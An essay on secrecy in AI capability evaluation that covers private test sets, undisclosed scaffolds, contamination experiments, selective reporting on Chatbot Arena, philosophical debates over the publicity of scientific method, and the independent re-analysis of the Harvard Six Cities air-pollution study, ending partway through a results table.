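# Private test sets, undisclosed scaffolds and the publicity of science in AI capability evaluation

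## What a capability test contains and why parts of it are kept secret

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solving competition mathematics problems or breaking into a computer network. Tests of what a system tends to do are called propensity evaluations. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run capability evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Many testers keep a private test set, which means they withhold the questions and usually the answers. Some also do not disclose how they set up the model.

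This secrecy appears to conflict with the publicity norm, which philosophers have debated in connection with introspection. Under this norm, scientific evidence must come from methods that other investigators can use and check. For a capability test, someone other than the tester must be able to carry out the procedure and find out whether the reported score is right.

### The parts of a test

In the simplest test, a model receives a question and returns an answer, and a grader compares the answer with a key. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often run several trials, and the score depends heavily on whether they require one success or success in every trial. A model that solves a task 75% of the time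 will solve it at least once in three trials about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time.

Many newer tests evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, such as running code or opening files. An agent needs a scaffold (many sources call it a harness), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, one model scored very differently with two scaffolds.

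| Part | What it consists of | Who normally sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Questions, or problems set in a simulated environment | The tester; the public, if the benchmark is open; the company whose servers run the model |
| Answer key | Reference answers, or a marking guide for open-ended tasks | The tester; sometimes the public |
| Grader | A program, a second AI model or human experts | The tester; the public, if the tester uses open-source software |
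| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory, control software | Whoever built it; readers, so far as the test report describes it |
| Budget | Limits on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts and time | The tester; readers, if the report gives it |
| Transcripts | The full record of each trial | The tester; often the developer; seldom the public |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, its reasoning effort, its safeguards | The developer in full; the tester in part |

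The developer of a model often sees more of a test than the public does. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them or train on them. The developer also holds records that a tester may lack, especially the model's intermediate reasoning. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have had access to this reasoning in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5.

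A model's name alone does not fully identify what was tested. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, test code version and all settings. Testers can follow this advice without publishing any of these records.

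### Three reasons for secrecy

Contamination is the inflation of a score because the model encountered test material, or something close to it, in training or during the test, as when an agent with a web browser finds the answers. Concern about contamination justifies withholding the questions, the answer key and the transcripts, since transcripts usually repeat the questions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's federal industry department, argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training material. To address the same concern, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has built a programme in which volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment.

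Preventing misuse is a separate reason for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain correct instructions for building one, so the questions, the answer key and the transcripts can all be hazardous. Part of the scaffold can be hazardous too if the tester used a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). For hazardous test sets, ISED recommends publishing how the tester created and validated the questions, along with general data about them and perhaps some made-up examples. ISED would let vetted recipients, such as government institutes, see more than the public, and it accepts that developers may need the details of any weakness to fix it.

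Companies keep unreleased models, proprietary scaffolds and a model's private reasoning secret because they are commercial property. The same reason can apply to test questions that a company has paid for. OpenAI wants reports to state the claim under test, the tasks, the scaffold, the budget, the methods of elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) and the checks on validity, all subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". ISED's list of things to withhold includes hazardous data, adversarial findings and test sets at risk of contamination, but has no commercial entry. There is therefore little reason, other than a commercial one, to keep a scaffold secret if it contains no jailbreak and no test questions.

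### How much contamination inflates a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, into the training text. They varied the number of copies from zero to 3,162 and kept the total amount of text constant for each model size.

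With up to about 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of the clean models, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. The models had memorised wording. When the researchers rephrased the problems, or kept the phrasing and changed the numbers, scores fell to the clean models' level, which was practically zero. Making the models choose their words more randomly also removed most of the gain, and at 1,000 copies it cut the score by a factor of about 40.

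Another measure reacted much sooner. Cross-entropy loss is low when a model gives high probability to the correct solution, token by token. The researchers fitted the loss on the test problems to the curve

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power spent on training and E is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test reached a lower loss than the E of the clean models. If the fitted curve holds indefinitely, which is a large assumption, one leaked copy achieved what no amount of clean training could. It did not visibly raise the score, though.

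These thresholds are hard to carry over to commercial models. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, compared with about 21% for the smallest model. A test set that leaks by accident would fill a far smaller share of a commercial training corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues found that additional fresh text diluted the effect, but also that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Models trained without the test set could solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment could not show how memory and real ability combine. The experiment is good evidence that leaked wording can inflate a score, but a poor basis for estimating how much of any commercial model's score comes from leaks.

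Rephrasing exposed the memorised answers here, but it is not a full alternative to secrecy because it would not catch a model that had practised on similar material. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of a model's fine-tuning data that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes on the live site.

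### Twenty-seven unpublished attempts

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the questions, so there is no fixed test set to leak. The main finding of Singh and colleagues is that the public could not see how many models a developer had tried there. They identified 27 anonymous variants that Meta was testing in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

Every score on the site is an estimate with some random error. If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, because luck usually contributes to the top result. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted one of their own models twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the ranges overlap and chance can explain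 the whole gap. LMArena cites this overlap as a defence, but a developer free to choose would still have published 1069.

The size of the advantage is disputed. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* do not help much, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in, and points out that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

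LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. The site marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Those votes correct the published score but do not reveal the scores of the rejected variants. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, complained that LMArena's first reply had not addressed this point.

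### Reproduction, replication and re-analysis

Reproduction means repeating an analysis with the same data and procedure. For example, an outsider applies the tester's grader to the tester's transcripts and checks whether the score is the same. Re-analysis means applying a different method or different assumptions to the same data, for instance by dropping questions that look faulty. Replication means investigating the same question with new data or a new run of the test.

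A new run counts as replication even if the questions are the same, because the answers will differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. The double submission to Chatbot Arena was a replication in this sense, and the two scores agreed within their margins of error.

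Reproduction and re-analysis require the tester's records. An outsider can attempt a replication without them by writing new questions of the same kind, if the tester has described how it wrote its own and the model is still available. But if the new score differs, nobody outside can tell without the original questions whether the old set was faulty or the new one was easier.

### An invented example

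Suppose that a developer announces that its new model answered 61% of 200 secret biology questions correctly, using a scaffold that it does not describe. The developer, the model and the test results in this example are invented. The model got 122 questions right, and the usual 95% sampling interval is

0.61 ± 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200) ≈ 0.61 ± 0.068

or about 54% to 68%. The calculation treats the 200 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If the tester kept drawing new sets and computing new intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the whole pool. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations report an interval of this kind. It allows for the luck of the draw and for nothing else.

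The answer key may contain errors. If 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, the correct score could be as high as 71% (the model was right on all 20 and lost the marks) or as low as 51% (it matched the wrong answer every time). Graders are sometimes faulty too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used open-source grading program scored the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%. They could find the fault because the program and the solutions were public, and the program's maintainers then corrected it.

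Some questions may have leaked. If the model had memorised the answers to 40 questions, it got 82 of the other 160 right, or 51%.

Elicitation may have been weak, in which case 61% is too low. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still rising at 100 million. Tuning the scaffold on the same questions that produce the final score makes the score too high. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and reporting results only on the rest. Here that would leave 40 to 60 questions for the final score, and the margin of error would grow from 7 points to between 12 and 15.

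The developer may also have reported selectively. Suppose it tested five variants, each with a true score of 57%, and reported only the highest result. If the errors in the measured scores were independent, that result would be about 61% on average. If the variants all answered the same questions, the errors would partly coincide and the increase would be smaller.

A larger test would not fix these faults. With 20,000 questions, the margin of error would fall below one point, but an answer key with one in ten answers wrong would distort the score as much as before. An outsider would need the questions and the answer key, some knowledge of the training data, the scaffold and its budget, and a list of every run to find the faults. Contamination and misuse are reasons to withhold the questions and the answer key, but the developer could publish the budget and the list of runs without revealing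 any questions.

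## Introspection and the dispute over whether evidence must be public

Introspection is how people find out about their own current thoughts, feelings and sensations. Psychologists depend on it whenever they ask a subject what she sees or how much something hurts, and nobody else can look into her mind to check the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists may treat such answers as evidence. Their dispute bears on secret tests because both sides had to spell out what the publicity norm requires, in particular what it means to say that other investigators "can" use a method.

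### Popper on testing and Merton on secrecy

Karl Popper gave the norm its best-known form in section 8 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which appeared in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. For Popper, a scientific statement is objective if different people can test it, and a scientist's own conviction, however strong, does not justify it. He therefore gave special weight to effects that anyone could in principle reproduce, and he thought no serious physicist would publish an effect without being able to give instructions for producing it.

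Popper also held that science progresses through criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), falsification in his work is partly logical (a hypothesis is false if one of its consequences is false) and partly a social activity in which scientists look for observations and inconsistencies that count against one another's theories.

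In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) listed four norms for how scientists should behave, and he called the one that bears on secrecy "communism". Under this norm, findings belong to the community because they come out of social collaboration. Discoverers still receive personal recognition, as Hillmert (2021) points out in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, but they do not own what they discovered. Merton regarded secrecy as the opposite of this norm, which calls for full and open communication. A chemist who keeps a repeatable experiment secret breaks the norm, even though Popper would count her result as testable.

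### Goldman's case against the norm

Alvin Goldman, a philosopher then at the University of Arizona, argued that scientists should give up the norm that evidence must be public and keep using introspective reports as evidence. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman (1997) describes the traditional view as requiring that different investigators can use a method and that those who use it will agree. Introspection seems to fail this test, because only the person who has an experience can answer questions about it by introspecting. Yet cognitive scientists regularly rely on their subjects' introspective reports, especially when they study consciousness. Anyone who accepts the norm has to deny that these reports are evidence.

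Research on blindsight, some of which Goldman cites, shows why introspective reports are hard to do without. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in a region of their visual field, but do much better than chance when pressed to guess what is there. Anyone can record the guesses, but the result is interesting because the patients guess correctly without conscious sight, and the main evidence for that is what they say.

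A defender of the norm can fall back on the weaker demand that others be able to check the method's reliability, even if they cannot use it themselves. If a woman claims to sense which way is north, for example, nobody else can share the sensation, but anyone can blindfold her, turn her round and compare her answers with a compass. Goldman rejects this weaker demand too.

Introspection has trouble meeting the requirement that evidence be public. To validate a report of pain or of a mental image, a researcher would need some other way to find out what the subject experienced. A brain scan does not provide one by itself, since researchers learn which brain activity accompanies which experience by asking people. If Goldman is right, scientists may accept evidence from a method that others can neither use nor validate.

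### Piccinini's definition of a public method

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of mind, wants to keep both the norm that scientific methods be public and the use of introspective reports. In *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods*, Piccinini (2003) argues that without the norm, scientific communities risk epistemic divergence, in which investigators answer the same question differently because their methods are not public. Under his definition, which he repeats in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (Piccinini, 2010), a method is public if different investigators can apply it to answer the same questions and obtain the same data when they do.

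Piccinini's example of a private method is a recipe for seeing auras. The observer places a person against a white background, stares at the middle of the person's forehead for at least 30 seconds and concentrates hard, until a coloured halo appears at the edge of vision. The recipe is clear and requires no special training, but most people who follow it see no halo. If scientists accepted private methods, Piccinini argues, they would have to accept the word of the gifted few who do see one. Those few would soon disagree. If one reported blue and another red, neither could correct the other, and a bystander who saw nothing would have no reason to believe either of them. The bystander also could not look for correlations between auras and anything else, such as illness, because that would require data on auras.

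For Piccinini, evidence can be public even if no one repeats the experiment. An astronomer may see an event in the sky that no other person or instrument records. The observation is still public, he argues, because nothing prevented others from looking, and because enough people know how to observe the sky for us to be confident that they would have recorded the same event.

He then applies the definition to introspection. Only the subject has her experience, but in an experiment the scientist is the observer and the data are the subject's reports. Piccinini's blog post *Should Scientific Methods and Data be Public?* describes introspection as self-measurement that generates public data. The subject works roughly like a thermometer, and other scientists can take readings from her by the same procedure.

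His test case is Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed with collaborators. A subject carries a beeper that goes off at random, and at each beep she writes down what she was experiencing just before it. The next day an investigator interviews her to get details and correct apparent mistakes. One subject, Fran, reported up to ten visual images at once, some of which seemed to last for hours or days. She also appeared not to divide what she saw into figure and background. Hurlburt predicted that ambiguous drawings, such as the one most people see alternately as a vase and as two faces, would not alternate for her, and his test confirmed this. The reports also fitted her behaviour. She used to watch three television sets at once, and she could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to others.

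The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt about the method, thought the dispute over publicity made little practical difference, since neither side would forbid a study the other allowed. Piccinini replies that the two sides would run the study differently. If reports are private, outsiders can reject one only when the subject contradicts herself, a position he attributes to Goldman. But subjects often contradict themselves, and an investigator who believes reports are public will ask more questions, look for independent evidence and collect more samples.

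Piccinini also criticizes a well-known 2002 experiment in which Lutz and colleagues grouped their subjects' descriptions of experience and compared the groups with brain activity. The researchers did not report how many people did the grouping, what assumptions they made, how far they agreed or whether they knew the hypothesis. Piccinini would have two people group the descriptions independently, without knowing the hypothesis, and would publish the rules they used. A reader who sees a capability score without the scaffold or the grading rules lacks the same sort of information.

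### Where the two arguments hold

Goldman is right about the strictest version of the norm, which requires that any investigator be able to make the same observation as the subject. Under that rule, psychologists could not study pain or mental imagery through reports. Piccinini does not defend this version, and he grants that people have more direct access to their own minds than others do. Velmans (1999) goes further in *Intersubjective Science* and argues that all observed phenomena are in a sense private to the observer. Two physicists who read the same thermometer each have their own visual experience of it, but their readings are public because both can look at the thermometer. This supports Piccinini's decision to look for publicity in the procedure and the reports instead of the experience.

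Piccinini's defence of introspection has weak points, however. The test with ambiguous drawings again depended on Fran's word, since only she could tell Hurlburt whether the drawings alternated. The three television sets are better evidence, but they support the claim that she could follow several things at once, not that an image lasted for days. Goldman's objection to the fallback still has force for an experience that leaves no trace in behaviour.

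Another difficulty is that Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed the same subject together and often disagreed about what was in her mind. Piccinini answers that they disagreed about how reliable the method was, and that Schwitzgebel would have got the same results if he had trusted it as much as Hurlburt did. This answer is too generous, because two aura readers who trust their method equally might also agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the investigators were free to disagree. Piccinini seems to accept this when he objects that people who claim to see auras cannot teach their method to unbiased parties. The definition of publicity ought to include the requirement that investigators be free to disagree.

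The argument from divergence is also weaker than it appears, because investigators who use public methods diverge too. *One Study Many Results* reviews cases in which several teams started with the same data and question but reached different answers because they made different statistical judgement calls. No team had a special incentive to reach a particular result. Maziarz, in *Conflicting results and statistical malleability*, similarly argues that two studies can conflict because their designs differ, even when both designs are plausible.

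People may still disagree when methods are public, but they can trace the disagreement to the choice that caused it, such as a rule for excluding data, and argue about that choice. If a method is private, they can only note that the answers differ. This more modest version of Piccinini's argument is enough to justify the norm that methods be public in most of science, and it does not depend on his account of introspection.

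Piccinini also distinguishes a public method from a reliable one. An open benchmark with a faulty answer key is public but unreliable. A secret test may be accurate, but outsiders have little way to tell.

### Private by nature and private by choice

Goldman could say that science would lose its evidence about experience if researchers refused to rely on introspective reports, since nobody chose to make minds private. His argument does not carry over to secret tests, because a tester who is asked for the questions can hand over a copy. Testers usually withhold them to prevent contamination or misuse or to protect commercial property.

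A tester worried about contamination can partly answer the demand for public evidence, since some secrecy may be necessary to have the evidence at all. This argument resembles Goldman's position. It justifies keeping the questions away from developers and the open web, but not refusing to show them to an outside checker who agrees to keep them confidential.

Someone who accepts Goldman's argument about introspection can still require testers to have the reliability of their tests publicly validated. There is no independent way to check introspection, but an outside expert can check a test by working through its answer key and comparing the scores of human specialists with those of novices.

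Whether a secret test counts as public on Piccinini's definition depends on what "can" means. If it means that others could apply the method in principle, nearly every secret test passes, because another laboratory with the question file and the model would presumably get a similar score. On this reading, the definition excludes little besides aura reading. If "can" means that others are allowed to apply the method, a secret test fails as soon as the tester refuses someone access. That reading may be too strict, since a doubter can't freely use a particle physics laboratory's accelerator either.

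In *Should Scientific Methods and Data be Public?* Piccinini recalls a conference discussion in which Allan Franklin, who writes on the philosophy of experiments, denied that publicity is necessary, because some experiments are too difficult or expensive to replicate. Piccinini answered that replication only has to be possible, and added that much depends on what "possible" means and on who counts as an investigator. Marcel Weber, another speaker, gave a more practical account, in which experimenters belong to a network that shares techniques and materials, so they often feel that they already know what a colleague did.

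The example of the lone astronomer helps to choose between the readings. Piccinini trusts the astronomer because nothing prevented others from looking, and because many people know enough about the method to be confident about what they would have seen. A secret test can lack both conditions. The tester prevents others from looking, and if it also hasn't disclosed how it wrote the questions and set up the model, outsiders cannot say what they would have found. It may be true that anyone else would have got the same score, but outsiders have no grounds for believing it.

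The tester can supply some of these grounds by describing its procedure fully enough for an outsider to build a similar test. Descriptions often lack that much detail. A reader who does experimental work in linguistics commented under Piccinini's post that researchers leave out the most critical details to stop others from publishing on the same problem. Even when the description is complete, somebody has to see the actual test to check whether the tester followed it and whether the questions contain errors.

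### Two laboratories, 70% and 40%

An invented case shows what divergence would look like with secret tests. Two laboratories test the same model for the ability to repair faults in software. Each uses 200 secret tasks and a scaffold that it does not describe. Laboratory A reports a score of 70% and laboratory B reports 40%. Treating each set as a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the difference is

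0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.093

or about 21 to 39 points, so luck in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation.

Each laboratory has reported a score on its own tasks, so both reports may be correct and the laboratories have not yet contradicted each other. They diverge in Piccinini's sense once both offer their scores as answers to the same question, such as whether the model can repair most faults in commercial software. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, the model needs them according to one laboratory but not the other.

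Laboratory A may have written easier tasks, or given the model better tools or more time. The model may have memorised some of A's solutions. B's grader may reject correct repairs. An outsider who has only the two percentages cannot tell which of these happened. Descriptions of both scaffolds would help, especially if one laboratory had allowed ten minutes for each task and the other ten hours. A swap would help more. Suppose that each laboratory, or a third party that both trust, runs each set of tasks with each scaffold and finds the following scores:

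| | Laboratory A's tasks | Laboratory B's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A's scaffold | 70% | 41% |
| Laboratory B's scaffold | 69% | 40% |

The scores depend almost entirely on the tasks. If the 41% and the 69% had been reversed, the scaffolds would have been responsible. Neither laboratory has to publish a task for this experiment. The experiment would still not show whether A's tasks were easy or the model had memorised them, so someone would have to read the tasks and investigate the training data.

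Matching scores would not have settled the matter either, because both laboratories could have reported 70% after copying their tasks from the same website or using the same faulty grader. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) warns that as scientists grow closer, they become more confident in their findings while the findings become less likely to replicate. Agreement between laboratories that share staff, tools and assumptions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories.

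### Relying on evidence that one cannot check

Most readers could not check a capability test even if they had every file, because they would need the relevant expertise and often a large computing budget. The philosopher John Hardwig described a similar problem in 1985, using experiments in high-energy physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, each member of a large physics team contributes expertise that no other member has, and nobody fully understands the evidence for the final result. Hardwig thought that either the group knows the result although no member does, or each member knows it vicariously, without possessing the evidence. He disliked both options, because the first suggests a kind of superorganism and the second departs too far from the ordinary concept of knowledge. He did hold that an expert's evidence gives other people a good reason to believe the expert,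 even though they do not have that evidence.

Publicity can therefore require that readers have some reason to think the people they rely on are competent and honest, but not that every reader check every result. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* distinguishes direct from indirect justifications for accepting a colleague's findings. A scientist who understands the colleague's methods and materials has a direct justification. One who knows the colleague's reputation, or where the data and the approach came from, has an indirect one. A scientist who has neither has no basis for trust. When an unknown tester publishes a score from undisclosed questions and an undisclosed scaffold, readers have almost no justification of either kind. If the tester is well known, its reputation can give them an indirect one.

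Reputation is a useful but limited safeguard against cheating. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued that scientists have a strong incentive not to cheat, because a cheat who loses his reputation also loses grants and collaborations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this works only if cheats expect to be caught. Researchers seldom try to replicate a result, and contradicted results persist in the literature. Twelve years passed before anyone debunked Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Cheating is even harder to detect when no outsider can inspect the test. One independent checker with access can therefore give considerable assurance to people who will never see the questions, provided they have reason to trust the checker.

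In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher of science Helen Longino argues that a community produces knowledge to the extent that it meets four conditions concerning criticism. It has publicly recognised venues for criticism. Its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. They share public standards for judging claims. They also treat one another as intellectual equals, with allowance for differences in expertise, so that nobody wins an argument through power alone.

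Secrecy makes Longino's demand for equality especially hard to meet, because a developer can answer any outside critic by saying that the critic has not seen the test. Her demand for a response to criticism also matters. If the maintainers of the faulty grading program that Schaeffer and colleagues examined had ignored the finding, the scores would have stayed wrong even though the program was open to inspection.

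### Commercial research and Merton's norm

In *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, Bright and Heesen (2023) use Merton's norm to distinguish science from other inquiry. On their view, a claim is scientific if researchers make it appropriately available to the scientific community and nobody asserts proprietary rights that stop others from accessing, using or evaluating it. Alchemists who kept secret journals fall short, and so do cranks, who publish everything and ignore every objection. A claim is more scientific the more fully it meets the norm.

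Bright and Heesen mainly target research inside companies. A company may withhold results to protect a product or avoid embarrassment, and it may abandon research that seems likely to give an unwelcome answer. They review evidence that companies have shared results selectively, designed studies to produce favourable outcomes and presented unfavourable outcomes as favourable. They concede that academics also do some of these things, but argue that the practices are more common and more harmful in commercial research. They attribute the difference to incentives, because academics have a strong incentive to share their results, while for a company sharing is at best incidental.

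The evidence about incentives is more persuasive than the verdict that commercial research is unscientific. Bright and Heesen openly looked for a criterion that would let them criticise commercial research, and they say they have no knockdown argument for the one they chose. The evidence about incentives comes largely from industries such as drugs and tobacco, but the incentive to report selectively exists whenever a developer tests its own model and decides what to publish. The anonymous variants that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena show that a leaderboard can allow selective reporting.

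Bright and Heesen's criterion is less helpful with hazardous material, because a government institute that withholds questions about weapons fails to meet it, as does a company that hides a bad score. The word "appropriately" may leave room for an exception, but they do not say how large it would be. They acknowledge that sharing work does not make it good, so openness about the procedure cannot replace a check on the results.

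### Four conditions of publicity

The arguments above suggest four conditions that a test should meet for outsiders to treat its score as scientific evidence, though none of these writers proposes this list.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The tester describes the procedure fully enough for a competent outsider to carry it out with materials of their own | Popper on instructions; Merton on open communication |
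| Access | Someone independent of the tester and of the tested party can run or inspect the actual test | Hardwig on reliance; Bright and Heesen on proprietary rights |
| Agreement | Separate investigators who apply the method to the same question get the same answer, within stated error | Goldman's statement of the traditional norm; Piccinini's definition |
| Criticism | Outsiders can find faults, and when they find them the published result changes | Popper on falsification; Longino on response to criticism |

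The word "can" in Piccinini's definition splits into two requirements, disclosure and access. Disclosure makes it possible in practice for others to apply the method. Access means that at least one independent person is allowed to examine the test itself. Access does not require publication, as researchers who re-analysed confidential health data have shown. The independent person must have no stake in the score, which rules out the model's developer and the tester's own staff.

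A method can meet some of the conditions and fail others. The recipe for seeing auras is disclosed and anyone may try it, but it does not produce agreement. Descriptive Experience Sampling has a published procedure, and other investigators can interview the same subject, though they cannot go back to the moment of the beep. An open benchmark with a faulty answer key can meet the conditions of disclosure, access and even agreement, since every laboratory will reproduce the same wrong score, which only criticism would correct.

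All four conditions can be partly met. A tester may describe its scaffold in detail but its questions only briefly, or let an outside checker see half of the tasks. Access is also worth less if the tester controls what the checker may publish. If a checker finds twenty wrong answers but has agreed not to disclose them, the published score stays the same.

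## Air-pollution records and face photographs, two precedents for checking withheld data

Epidemiologists and testers of face recognition software have long published results based on data they cannot release. When critics demanded the health records behind a Harvard study of air pollution, Harvard let an outside team re-analyse them. NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that its developers never see. In both cases, an independent party produced or checked the numbers while the data stayed private.

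### The Six Cities study and the demand for its records

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues published the Harvard Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to a higher risk of death. They had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for age, sex, smoking, education, body mass index and exposure to dust and fumes at work, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

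The researchers used the Cox proportional-hazards model, which in simplified form is

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

where h(t) is a person's death rate at time t, h₀(t) is the baseline rate for people of the same sex and age group, x is the average concentration of fine particles in the person's city, and the z terms stand for smoking, education and so on. The most and least polluted cities differed by 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre, so the relative risk between them is exp(18.6β). A relative risk of 1.26 makes β about 0.0124, which means a death rate about 13% higher for every additional 10 micrograms. The 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 1.08 to 1.47.

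In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on this study and a larger one to justify new national limits on fine particles. The larger study, of 552,138 adults in American Cancer Society records, had found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), critics suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent long-term exposure. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted the original data. Some argued that data collected with federal money should be public. Others replied that the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, and that the researchers and their institutions had intellectual property rights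 in the data.

Harvard resolved the dispute by asking the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent re-analysis, and the American Cancer Society then did the same. The institute usually gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines, so its funders had reasons to hope for opposite results.

### Who got access, and on what terms

The institute appointed a nine-member panel to oversee the project and excluded anyone who had worked on either study. One panel member, Suresh Moolgavkar, had published doubts about how the studies handled smoking. A separate advisory board included another published critic, Frederick Lipfert, along with employees of Mobil and General Motors and people from the American Lung Association and the United Auto Workers.

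Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel considered their expertise and then their conflicts of interest, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or research meant to support a position on the EPA's limits. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which grew to 31 people from 13 institutions.

In March 1998 all parties signed a memorandum on access. The original researchers kept ownership of their data. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility, show the data to nobody outside the agreement, and return or destroy every copy at the end. The institute agreed to publish complete descriptions of all methods, analyses and results. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but took no part in the re-analysis. They later wrote that they had agreed to it without knowing who the analysts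 would be or how far the work would go.

### What the auditors could and could not check

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. They then tried other statistical models.

For the Six Cities study, the auditors compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the computer files. One baseline questionnaire and two death certificates were missing. Most answers matched, but 5 to 6% of the entries on exposure at work were wrong. The auditors also found a programming error that had cut short the recorded follow-up of some subjects. It had removed about 1% of the total observation time, with the largest losses in two of the less polluted cities. This uneven loss could have biased the comparison between cities, but correcting the errors did not materially change the results.

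The pollution measurements were harder to audit. The original database no longer existed, so the auditors used a reconstructed file. They could tell from the file that the researchers' rules for rejecting measurements had changed between years, but they found no record of those rules written at the time. Applying one of the rules to all years made little difference in most cities but changed the average for Topeka by about 15%.

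The records of the American Cancer Society study were in worse condition. The society had destroyed the paper questionnaires and death certificates after microfilming them, and it had lost other documents when it moved from New York to Atlanta. Programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. When Krewski's team put them back, the estimated risks rose slightly. The auditors could not check the pollution data at all, so the team compiled a new set from federal databases and got essentially the same results. An AI tester who deletes test transcripts would put a later auditor in a similar position, except that the auditor may be unable to collect the data again if the model has been retired.

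### How close the new estimates came

The institute reported a relative risk of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with the published 1.26, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, against 1.17. Krewski's team then varied the assumptions. The table shows the team's estimates for deaths from all causes in the Six Cities study.

| Analysis | What the analysts changed | Relative risk (95% interval) |
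| --- | --- | --- |
| Published result, 1993 | – | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) |
| Base model | Allowed only for age and sex | 1.33 (1.14–1.54) |
| Original model | Used the original researchers' choice of factors | 1.29 (1.11–1.50) |
| Full model | Added factors such as marital status and alcohol, and let effects differ by sex | 1.27 (1.09–1.49) |
| Extended model | Kept a smaller selection of those factors | 1.28 (1.09–1.49) |
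| Poisson model, fixed pollution | Changed the type of model | 1.32 (1.13–1.53) |
| Poisson model, changing pollution | Let each city's pollution vary from year to year | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |

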